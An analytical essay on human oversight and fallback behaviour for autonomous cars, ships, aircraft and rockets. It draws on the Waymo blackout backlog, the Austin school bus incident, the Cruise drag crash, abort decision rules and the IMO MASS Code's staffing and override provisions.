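The 30-second figure is an assumption, because Waymo has not published how long it takes to handle a request. Helping a car boxed in by traffic might take much longer than answering a yes-or-no question. At five minutes per request, the same queue would take 107 minutes to clear.

A staff shortage may not be the whole explanation. At 30 seconds each, 70 agents could have answered a question about every one of the 7,000 dark signals in 50 minutes. Either the requests took much longer than 30 seconds, or something else delayed the answers. Soon after the event, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. In its account, Waymo confirmed a backlog but didn't explain how it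 managed the queue.

The order in which agents answer requests matters because stalled cars block one another, as Smith noticed in pictures from the blackout. If agents answer the oldest request first, they may clear a car that can't move until the one in front of it does. Stalled cars also add to the congestion, which creates more difficult situations for other cars and slows down the crews sent to retrieve the stalled ones.

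An event that leaves more autonomous cars needing remote help can also make that help harder to reach. The San Francisco power outage affected mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could cut the connection to hundreds of cars when rubble and broken traffic lights mean they need help and ambulances need the roads.

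Hiring more agents would be expensive. A company would need 750 agents on duty to clear 1,500 requests within one minute at 30 seconds each, and almost all of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Zoox's letter describes a cheaper measure, reducing the number of available robotaxis when the remote staff are stretched. That should work well when demand rises gradually, but less well in a sudden blackout, when the cars are already in traffic.

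Waymo chose to make its cars request help less often. There is a good case for this, because each request takes longer to answer when the queue is long. Suppose that crossing a junction wrongly is as bad as 1,000 waits of ten seconds each. By Chow's rule for declining to answer, a car that can get a reply in ten seconds should request help unless it estimates a more than 99.9% chance of crossing safely. If the reply takes ten minutes, the wait is 60 times as long and the threshold falls to 94%. A fixed threshold that works when few cars need help will therefore produce too many requests in a blackout.

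The drawback is that cars will now cross some junctions where an agent would have told them to wait. How serious this is depends on how often the agents' answers used to change what the cars did, which Waymo has not disclosed.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick reply does not help if it is wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident involving an empty Waymo car in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. An oncoming school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it.

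The car's software then sent the remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The software had chosen the right action, but the person overruled it. The human drivers of five other vehicles at the scene also passed the bus.

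Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter because the car was stationary and the stop arms stayed out until after it had left. The agent may have misread the picture.

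The incident is awkward for the companies because all seven had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo says it checks in every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, and cites a car that delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

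A car can check a proposed path in this way because its sensors detect cyclists and walls regardless of what the agent says. Checking an answer about what a scene means is much harder. The software requested help with the bus because it could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had no firm basis for overruling the agent. The companies' assurance is therefore plausible for advice that would cause a collision with something the sensors can detect, but weak for advice about a stop signal, a police officer's gesture or a traffic law, which may be just what the car needs help with.

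Software could treat the agent's reply as evidence instead of a final answer. Suppose the software puts the probability that the bus's signals are active at 60%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.02) ÷ (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

If passing a loading school bus is 50 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when it is more than 98% sure that the signals are off. It is 97% sure, so it should keep waiting or ask someone else. A second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would reduce the probability that the signals are on from 3% to about 0.06%. Second opinions would double the work for those questions, so a company would have to reserve them for cases where a mistake could hurt someone.

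Waymo's current safeguards apply mainly to its agents. Waymo told Markey in a letter that an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to live requests. This may keep the same person from repeating the mistake, but it doesn't stop the first one from affecting a vehicle on the road.

Senator Markey's office has announced legislation on where remote staff work, how fast their connections are, what qualifications they hold and what companies must report. Reporting seems the most useful of these. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was already in the United States, and a rule about connection speed would not have shortened the queue that was San Francisco's main problem. The announcement does not mention how many staff a company needs when many cars need help at once.

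### Remote operations centres at sea

IMO's MASS Code for autonomous ships covers staffing in more detail. People operate a ship remotely from a remote operations centre, which is part of what the authorities approve. For each ship it operates, a centre should hold a separate certificate and a separate document that sets the minimum staff for that ship. If it operates several ships, it also needs an approved plan for sharing out the watches.

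Under the Code, minimum staffing must allow for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. Waymo, by contrast, plans its staffing from records of how often cars request help in each city and at each time of day, and no US federal standard requires it to do more. Under the Code, remote operators should also be at least as well qualified as international rules require seafarers to be, and should have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take responsibility for it.

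Several provisions deal with an operator responsible for more than one ship. A screen that shows alerts from several ships should group them by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the ship's master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

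These provisions would have helped in San Francisco, but they would be hard to apply to taxis. A company that kept a dedicated person ready for every car would lose much of what it saves by not employing drivers. The cost is easier to bear for a large ship, and its operators usually have more time to respond.

The Code is not yet binding and does not say how many ships one operator may handle. A company could still plan its staffing on the assumption that emergencies rarely happen at the same time, even though one storm or satellite failure might affect ten of its ships. A flag state could test the plan by asking how many ships a single event might affect and how long the last ship would wait for help.

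The connection between ship and shore should survive any single failure, and if it degrades too far the ship should enter a fallback state. The centre can also fail, for example by losing power. IMO wants arrangements that keep such a failure from putting any ship in an unsafe state, so every ship needs something safe to do when the centre does not respond.

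## Aborting and falling back to a safer state

If nobody takes over or answers a request for help, an autonomous vehicle has to make itself as safe as it can with whatever still works. A car usually does this by stopping. It aims for a minimal risk condition, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash.

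Some stopping places are much safer than others. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to rank them, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or the entrance of a hospital emergency department. Ships and aircraft have comparable options:

| | Car | Ship | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Leave the road and park | Return to a berth | Land at the planned airport or one nearby |
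| | Stop on a wide shoulder | Anchor in sheltered water | Land on any runway that is long enough |
| | Stop on a narrow shoulder | Hold position under power, clear of traffic | Land in an open field |
| Worst | Stop in a traffic lane | Drift without power | Come down on water |

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so all of its options require it to keep flying for a while.

The best option depends on what has gone wrong. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry for *minimal risk condition* gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser scanner might do better to stop immediately. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of these conditions, because different faults leave it able to do different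 things. If the steering fails, for example, the car may only be able to brake.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguishes between a car that stops in its path as a planned fallback and one that stops there because its driving system is too badly damaged to do anything else. Both stops pose the same danger to a driver coming up behind, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next one has to know which kind occurred.

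### Why the UN rules say "mitigated"

The UN driving rules of 2026 call the target state a "mitigated risk condition", probably because "minimal" suggests that a stopped car is as safe as it can be. The UN's experts were already uneasy about this in 2020, when they chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) made a similar change, from a January definition in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised" to a June definition that referred only to reducing the risk of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators were still replacing the older term in the draft UN Regulation's test tables in May 2026.

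The new term is more accurate, but under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the rules establish only when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

In an April 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, SAE International pointed out that a manufacturer has to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one, but not a car that reaches one in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped on a railway crossing could therefore count as a success under this reporting requirement. Regulators would probably learn of a resulting collision in other ways, but they might not learn of a near miss.

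### When nobody responds

According to AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules require a vehicle to reach a mitigated risk condition by itself if its fallback user is absent or doesn't respond. SAE International proposed guidance that features with or without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the negotiators had not fully worked out how the two kinds of feature might differ in falling back, so their experts recommended leaving out an explanation rather than speculating.

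Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, a vehicle's safety concept may include an operator, on board or remote, who may ask the vehicle to stop but may not drive it. Once it has stopped, the operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. This is useful because the vehicle can stop quickly without first finding a good place to park. Manufacturers applying for approval must describe their fallback strategy, including how the vehicle handles conditions outside its operational design domain.

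In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added EU requirements for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at up to 30 km/h. If one detects misuse or damage, it must go directly to its minimal risk condition. But if it only appears to have left its ODD, for instance because of a brief error in its estimated position, it may continue once it has confirmed that it is inside.

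### When to abort

An autonomous system should abort when stopping has a lower expected harm than continuing. Expected harm is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, and it must include harm to people outside the vehicle.

BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), a guide to choosing these manoeuvres, considers both the risk of the manoeuvre and the risk of the condition in which it ends. The expected harm of a stop is therefore roughly

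harm while getting there + (harm per minute while stopped × minutes until help arrives)

If several stops are possible, the system should compare continuing with the best of them.

Suppose a driverless car with one passenger is on a motorway when its main camera begins to fail. If it stops in its lane, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision before help arrives. If it stops on the shoulder, the chance is 1 in 10,000. If it continues slowly to the next exit, there is a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the barrier. A collision while stopped in either place would injure the passenger and two people in another vehicle, while hitting the barrier would injure only the passenger.

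| Choice | Expected injuries to the passenger | Expected injuries to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to the shoulder and stop | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Stop in lane | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Continue to the exit | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Stopping on the shoulder is clearly the best choice. In a tunnel with no shoulder, the car should continue to the exit, even though it is outside its envelope, because stopping would cause more injuries. A manufacturer that counted only injuries to its own passenger would have the car stop, which would put other drivers at risk. If the rescue service arrived twice as fast, the expected injuries from stopping in lane would fall to about 0.0015, and the car should stop.

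Real cars don't have such precise probabilities, and a car with a failing camera may not assess its own condition accurately. Designers therefore turn much of the comparison into fixed rules, such as "pull over after a minor collision". A fixed rule is quick and easy to check, but it will be wrong in some cases.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

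According to Cruise's recall filing, the software classified the impact as a side collision, and so tried to move the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the pedestrian's lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras until the final stop, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

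The crash is a strong argument against treating a fallback as safe in itself. The car had already stopped, and the danger came from its manoeuvre towards the roadside. Moving there is usually safer than staying in a traffic lane, but not when a person is trapped under the car.

Even a small chance that someone is under a stopped car should keep it from moving. By the motorway figures, moving from the lane to the shoulder prevents 0.0027 expected injuries. If moving would certainly injure anyone underneath, the car should stay where it is when the chance that someone is there exceeds 0.27%, or about 1 in 370. The threshold should be even lower in slow city traffic, where standing in a lane is less dangerous. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should assume that the chance she is underneath is far above these thresholds.

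California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying, among other things, that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Requiring every car to stay still after any collision would also cause problems, because stopped cars can block ambulances, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. A better rule would let the car move only after its sensors, or a person looking through its cameras, confirmed that nobody was underneath or beside it.

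### The point of no return

Aborting can be right at one moment and wrong a few seconds later. Before each take-off, airline pilots work out a decision speed, called V1. It is the highest speed at which they can begin to abort and still stop on the runway. It is also high enough that, if an engine fails at about that speed, the aircraft can take off safely on the remaining power.

Suppose an airliner accelerates at 2 m/s² along a runway 2,500 metres long. If the pilot decides to abort, it continues at the same speed for two seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s². An abort at speed *v* uses this much runway, in metres:

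*v*²/4 + 2*v* + *v*²/6

If the aircraft aborts at 75 m/s, it uses 2,494 metres of runway in total and stops just before the end. It reaches 80 m/s only 2.5 seconds later, but an abort from that speed takes 2,827 metres, so the aircraft would run off the end at 44 m/s, or about 160 km/h.

Above V1, a pilot who loses an engine should normally take off, fly a circuit and land with the whole runway available. In 2008 the captain of a Learjet in Columbia, South Carolina, aborted above V1 after tyres burst. The aircraft ran off the runway and burned, killing four of the six people on board. The NTSB's probable cause included the operator's poor tyre maintenance and the late abort.

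The exception is an aircraft that can't fly. In 2017 an MD-83 airliner began its takeoff from Ypsilanti, Michigan, with a jammed elevator, the surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. Wind had damaged the elevator while the aircraft was parked, and the crew could discover this only when they tried to lift off. The captain aborted the takeoff above V1. The aircraft ran off the runway, but all 116 people on board survived. Both the usual rule and its exception follow from comparing the expected harm of stopping with that of continuing.

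Road vehicles also have points of no return. A car that detects a fault halfway across a railway crossing should clear the tracks before it stops. Its designers therefore have to program both when to begin an abort and when an abort is no longer allowed.

### Rockets that end their own flight

Range safety staff have even less time to stop a rocket that veers towards a town. At 2 km/s, it travels 10 km in the five seconds an officer takes to decide. Large rockets therefore usually carry a flight termination system, which shuts down the engines or breaks up the rocket so that it falls in an area people have been told to avoid.

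For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking displays and sent the command to terminate a rocket's flight by radio. On many rockets, an onboard computer now makes the decision by comparing the rocket's position and speed with limits that safety staff set before launch. In February 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with an onboard system as its primary means of termination.

Speed is only one reason for the change. An onboard system doesn't need a radio link to the ground, and the launch site needs fewer radars, transmitters and staff, which makes frequent launches cheaper. An onboard system also avoids the kind of mistake that led safety officials to terminate the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in May 2017. They had lost the rocket's tracking data, but Rocket Lab's investigation found that the rocket had been on course and that a contractor had set up ground equipment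 incorrectly.

Computers have taken over only part of the decision to end a flight. People still choose the limits and can call off a launch before lift-off. When NASA's Space Launch System flew in 2022, officers on the ground could still send the command to end the flight. Giving the rest of the decision to a computer is easier to defend for a rocket than for a car. The limits concern position and speed, which the rocket can measure well, and ending the flight is nearly always safer for the public than letting a stray rocket continue. A self-driving car may have to identify what it has hit before it can determine whether moving is safe.

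### Who should be able to abort

A person can abort because of a hazard that nobody listed, such as the swimmers in front of the harbour ferry, but may react slowly or be looking elsewhere. The alternative is an independent monitor, a small program or circuit that runs separately from the main software and stops the operation when a simple limit is broken. It can react in a fraction of a second, but only to the conditions its designers chose.

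A designer can also combine the two. Suppose a person misses 20% of the situations that call for an abort and a monitor misses 5%, and each needlessly aborts 1 trip in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Who can abort | Dangerous situations missed | Needless aborts per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 20% | 1 |
| The monitor alone | 5% | 1 |
| Either one | 1% | About 2 |
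| Only both together | 24% | About 0.001 |

Either the human or the monitor should be able to abort alone where a needless stop does little harm, as in a car park or on a metro. A needless abort during take-off can be dangerous, so there is a better case for leaving the decision to the pilots and using the monitor to warn them. Requiring both to agree makes sense only where a needless abort would be worse than most of the dangers that aborting is meant to prevent.

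The 1% figure holds only if the person and the monitor fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can cause both to fail. Uber's test car in Tempe had no independent second layer because Volvo's emergency braking was off.

Automatic protection can also cause accidents. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On the second flight, the pilots cut the power to the motor MCAS was using, but they were flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand. The investigators' data indicate that the crew then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

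### Overrides and fallback states at sea

Under the MASS Code, the means of overriding a ship's automatic navigation should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to give a person control immediately. The IMO gives no reasons for this provision, but some are apparent. An operator who has just heard an alarm may be startled, and every extra step adds to the response time. If the override ran through the navigation software, a fault in that software could also disable the override. Control should pass to the person immediately because the faulty system keeps steering the ship during any delay.

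The 737 MAX pilots had switches that stopped MCAS, but they had no workable way to control the tail at the speed they were flying. An override therefore needs testing under the conditions in which people will use it, including high speed, heavy load and power failure. An override also creates a security risk, since an intruder could use it. The IMO wants a separate mechanism for cutting off a remote operations centre whose security has been compromised.

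In the Code, an override means taking over control, so it helps only if somebody is available and understands the situation. Otherwise the ship depends on its fallback states. IMO wants the designers to define in advance the conditions for entering and leaving each fallback state and the steps involved, and to make all of this testable. The ship's record should list the fallback states and explain any order in which the ship tries them. A surveyor could then simulate a failure on a calm day and compare what the ship does with the record.

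Tests matter because a ship may go for years without needing its fallback, so a good record in ordinary service is almost no evidence that the fallback works. For example, when SpaceX's Starship rocket tumbled out of control in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosives as intended, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX had to strengthen the system before the next flight.

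Showing that a fallback is reliable takes many tests. If a ship holds its position in all of 60 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, most of which would have to be in a simulator.

A second fallback can reduce the number of trials needed if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The IMO wants layers of protection to be mainly independent and proportional in number to the risk. For example, a ship needs working thrusters and a position signal to hold its position, but it can drop anchor without either if the water is shallow enough. If each method fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. A second fallback that also used the thrusters would add much less protection.

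Hawkins and colleagues apply the same demand to autonomous systems in general. Their safety case needs evidence that a system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context as well as inside it. Nobody can test every situation outside that context, but a fallback can work even if the system doesn't recognise the hazard. For example, to anchor safely, a ship has to detect that something is wrong and that the place is suitable for anchoring. Checking in advance whether a place is suitable is much easier than checking everything that might go wrong.

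## The argument for human oversight, premise by premise

A well-tested fallback can make a ship or car safe without anybody's help, so the case for keeping a person in reserve needs an argument of its own. The usual argument concerns safety and has five premises:

1. Evidence that a system is safe covers only its operational envelope.
2. Nobody can assume that the system will perform well outside it.
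3. People cope better than machines with unfamiliar situations.
4. Somebody or something will notice in time that the system has left its envelope.
5. The person will have the time, information and authority to act.

Therefore a person should be able to intervene.

The conclusion is modest, since it doesn't require anyone to approve every move. But it depends on all five premises, and some have much better support than others.

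### What the evidence covers

Designers test a system in its stated conditions and a little beyond them, and regulators approve it for the stated conditions. The International Maritime Organization therefore wants a ship's software to have an explicit operational design domain, and wants it used only for what the ship's approved description allows.

The evidence doesn't cover exactly the same conditions as the envelope, though. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses on ordinary city streets, so the evidence for part of the envelope was weaker than it looked. A person called only when the software left the envelope would not have helped with the buses. Engineers can also get some evidence about conditions outside the envelope by testing a fallback with broken sensors or in weather beyond the limits.

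An autonomous system's performance can collapse in unfamiliar conditions, as it did in some of the *Fail2Drive* simulations, but uncertainty about how a system will perform doesn't mean it will perform badly. A ferry with a wind limit of 12 m/s, for example, may well berth safely in winds of 13 m/s.

It is also unclear how well a person would perform outside the system's operational envelope. Nobody has tested the harbour ferry's autonomous system or its human operator on a crossing full of swimmers. Uncertainty about the machine is a reason to prefer a person only if there is separate evidence that the person would do better.

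### Whether people cope better with the unfamiliar

People drive using knowledge from the rest of their lives. A driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock can work out that a police officer wants to hold traffic back, and a driver who finds a fire hose across the street knows why they shouldn't run over it. Driving software learns what to do from a much narrower set of examples. Several recent research models recognised a hazard and then failed to brake for it.

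The main evidence on the other side is the crash record of Waymo, the largest driverless fleet in the United States. Waymo compared human drivers with its own cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault, and Waymo adjusted the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

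The safety institute IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that researchers judged 64 of the cars' crashes in about 50 million driverless miles to be serious enough for a police report.

These results are a strong argument against putting an ordinary driver back at the wheel for the whole journey. They are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar events, because nearly all of the miles were driven inside the operational envelope. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

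A crash rate over all miles also hides what happens on a few of them. Suppose the cars were outside their envelope for one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 miles in total. At 100 times the human rate of injury crashes, they would have had about ten on those miles, out of roughly 180 altogether. Without those ten, the reduction would have been 83% instead of 82%. Waymo's figures therefore can't establish whether the cars drive excellently or terribly outside their envelope.

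The record also covers cars that had help from remote staff, so it can't show how the cars would have done on their own. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that blocks a fire engine for half an hour without touching anything.

The human side of the comparison is similarly limited because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas the argument for oversight is about a sober, attentive one. Waymo uses a simulated attentive driver in other research, but can't calculate a crash rate for real ones because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

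A person who takes over from an automated system is also not equivalent to one who has been driving all along. The professional pilots of Air France 447 never understood the situation they faced after the autopilot disconnected. In Austin, Waymo's software correctly stopped for a school bus, but a remote agent then gave it the wrong answer.

So the premise is doubtful as a general claim about people and machines. Fortunately for the argument, it can be weaker. A person who is worse than the machine on average can still be worth having, provided that the person steps in mostly when the machine is about to fail. Let *m* be the probability that the machine alone would fail after leaving its envelope. Let *r* be the probability that the person rescues the situation when the machine would have failed, and *s* the probability that the person spoils it when the machine would have succeeded. If all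 failures are equally bad, the person reduces the number of failures when

*m* × *r* > (1 − *m*) × *s*

Suppose a person prevents half of the machine's failures but causes a failure in 1% of the cases it would have handled successfully. If the machine alone would fail in 30% of exits from its operational envelope, then in 1,000 exits the person prevents 150 failures and causes 7. If better software cuts the machine's failure rate to 1%, the same person prevents 5 failures and causes about 10, so intervention now adds failures overall even though the person performs no worse than before.

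Limiting what the person can do may solve this problem. Someone steering a car at 130 km/h has many ways to spoil things, but someone who can only press a button to stop a car in a car park has few, so *s* can be close to zero.

### Noticing the exit

IMO wants an autonomous function to detect whether it is operating within its design domain. The crew and remote operators should get an alert if a system critical to the ship has left its domain or is about to leave. This is realistic for strong wind, poor visibility or a dead radar, since instruments can detect each of them.

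It is much less realistic for conditions that nobody listed, because the software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs misses some hazards and raises many false alarms.

A person who is watching may notice what the monitor misses, as anyone on the quay would see the swimmers. The argument therefore depends on human attention, and people are bad at watching reliable automation. An operator who relies on alarms can miss whatever the monitor misses, so covering its gaps requires watching for hours.

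### Time, information and authority

The argument assumes that a human will have enough time to intervene. This is true for many ships in open water but doubtful for cars on a motorway. A designer can check it in advance by comparing how soon a response is needed with how long a human takes to respond.

The premise that the person will have accurate information is harder to check, because the fault that forces a handover may also corrupt what they see, as it did on Air France 447.

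Giving a human final authority can conflict with safety. Waymo's cars can reject a remote agent's advice, which protects people when the agent is wrong but leaves the agent unable to overrule the software when the software is wrong. Giving the agent the last word would fix that problem but remove the protection against the agent's mistakes.

Missing any one of these steps defeats the intervention, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose somebody notices 80% of exits in time, the person is ready before the deadline in 70% of those cases, and then does the right thing in 80% of the cases that remain:

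0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 45%

The person handles only 45% of the exits, although each figure sounds respectable on its own. Intervention is still worth making possible if the vehicle has a fallback for the other 55%, but a 45% success rate is a poor reason to approve a vehicle with no other protection.

The figures also depend on the kind of intervention. Someone who only has to stop a slow ferry needs less time and information than someone who has to steer it through the swimmers, so the argument supports letting a human stop the system more strongly than it supports letting them take control.

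### Someone to answer for the outcome

A separate argument for human oversight is based on accountability. If a ship runs down a fishing boat, the families will want someone to explain the decision and bear the consequences, and software can't do either. On this view, a person should be in charge even if the machine is the better navigator.

The law of the sea has long given this role to the ship's master, and IMO keeps it in the MASS Code. A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to learn about the ship and its situation before taking command. The software should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, and the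 master should receive the ship's alerts at all times.

In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz argues that naming a master isn't enough, because the person responsible may lack the information, time, authority or means to intervene. Neves da Luz calls this danger a "capability gap". For example, international law obliges a ship's master to help people in danger at sea, but a master ashore can't lift anyone out of a life raft unless the ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew. The Code calls for such equipment. Neves da Luz also notes that the Code assigns responsibility for operating the ship but leaves civil and criminal liability to other law.

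The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the objection its best-known name, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe crash fits this description in part. The operator had been looking away from the road and bore some of the blame. But Uber had switched off or delayed the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert, which people are known to do badly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Only the operator was prosecuted, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023 and receiving three years' probation.

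Elish's objection is a good reason to match responsibility to control, either by giving the operator more control or by moving the responsibility elsewhere. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, California held the company responsible and barred its driverless cars from freeways, without needing an individual driver to blame. The need for someone to answer therefore supports having an identifiable party, which may be a company, that regulators and courts can reach. It doesn't by itself require a person ready to override the system.

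There is still some value in having a named master. A large company can spread a decision over so many departments that nobody feels responsible for it, whereas a master has a reason to refuse to sail with a faulty radar. This works only if the master can refuse, which is why IMO asks companies to preserve the master's overriding authority. The Code also calls for records detailed enough to reconstruct what the people and the software did, from which investigators can establish whether the master had a realistic chance to intervene.

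### Three alternatives to a person in reserve

Some engineers would rather remove the need for human intervention than improve it. They can prevent the system from leaving its envelope, let the system handle exits itself, or widen the envelope so much that exits rarely happen.

The simplest policy is to keep the system from ever leaving its envelope. Driverless metros come close to this, and a ferry company can cancel a crossing when the forecast wind is near the limit. A wide margin means cancelling some trips, but it avoids handovers. The policy works well when the operator can control or predict the surroundings. However, it can't stop a sensor from failing, and a ship a week from port has to ride out a storm even if its envelope doesn't cover one. It also can't protect against a condition missing from the envelope's definition, because the operator has no limit to follow.

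The case for letting the machine perform its own fallback is stronger. Software can begin to brake in a fraction of a second, can't fall asleep, and behaves in service roughly as it did in tests. The UN driving rules already depend on this fallback, because they require the car to stop itself when the driver doesn't respond. If the fallback is good enough to protect a sleeping driver, it can protect everyone, and the handover is mostly a convenience.

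The weakness of relying on an automated fallback is that it can need as much understanding as ordinary driving. The Cruise car dragged a woman along the street while carrying out a manoeuvre that is usually safe. People also still have work to do after a fallback. After the San Francisco blackout, they had to retrieve stalled Waymo cars. But recovering a stopped vehicle suits a person much better than grabbing the wheel of a moving one, because there is more time to look around, ask a colleague and change one's mind.

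Waymo's expansion is the best example of widening the envelope. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was preparing to run cars without drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and to begin driverless tests on freeways in Dallas. The crash figures are a moral reason to favor this approach. If a strict staffing rule had left a tenth of Waymo's 271 million miles to human drivers, those drivers would have had about 84 more injury crashes than the cars did on those miles. Anyone who favors more oversight and fewer driverless miles has to count those injuries too. Widening the envelope also reduces the number of handovers that people could get wrong.

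But a company can widen its written limits faster than it gathers evidence to support them. Freeways were inside Waymo's approved domain when its cars drove into closed lanes, and by November the company had stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Widening the limits turns some exits from the envelope into failures inside it, which are harder to catch because no limit is broken. Rare events are a further obstacle, because those that remain take ever more miles to find and nobody has practice with them.

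The three policies work better together than alone. A company can cancel trips in doubtful weather, build a fallback for when the system still leaves its operating limits, and widen those limits as evidence grows. Each step leaves less for a person to do in the first few seconds after the system leaves them.

### What the law asks

Three sets of rules show how differently lawmakers have translated the argument into duties:

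| | MASS Code (ships) | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US directive on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary since July 2026 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Military policy since January 2023 |
| Who must be able to intervene | Crew, remote operators and the master | People to whom the system's user assigns oversight | Commanders and operators |
| What happens at the limits | The ship enters a fallback state | People must be able to halt the system in a safe state | The weapon ends the engagement or asks the operator |
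| Time for the person | "Ample time" | Not specified | Not specified |

Section 8.7 of the MASS Code is the most demanding. IMO wants crew and remote operators to be able to interpret the system's output, supervise the system, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it. It also wants the people responsible to "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software without risk to the outcome of the task, which nobody could guarantee. Taken literally, that standard would rule out a ship whose crew sleeps while the software keeps watch.

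In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of the draft text, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in the Code, because it defines autonomous equipment as working without human intervention and then requires human oversight of it. But the definition applies "under specified conditions", so a function can be autonomous inside its limits and still need a person outside them. Friedman's objection does succeed against the word "always", because a ship saves little by being autonomous if a person has to be ready at every moment.

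IMO's safety committee is due to start planning a trial period for the Code in December 2026. Neves da Luz suggests using the trial to test what happens when operators try to override a ship under time pressure or receive competing alerts from several ships. Failed interventions and near misses would be more informative than a count of uneventful voyages.

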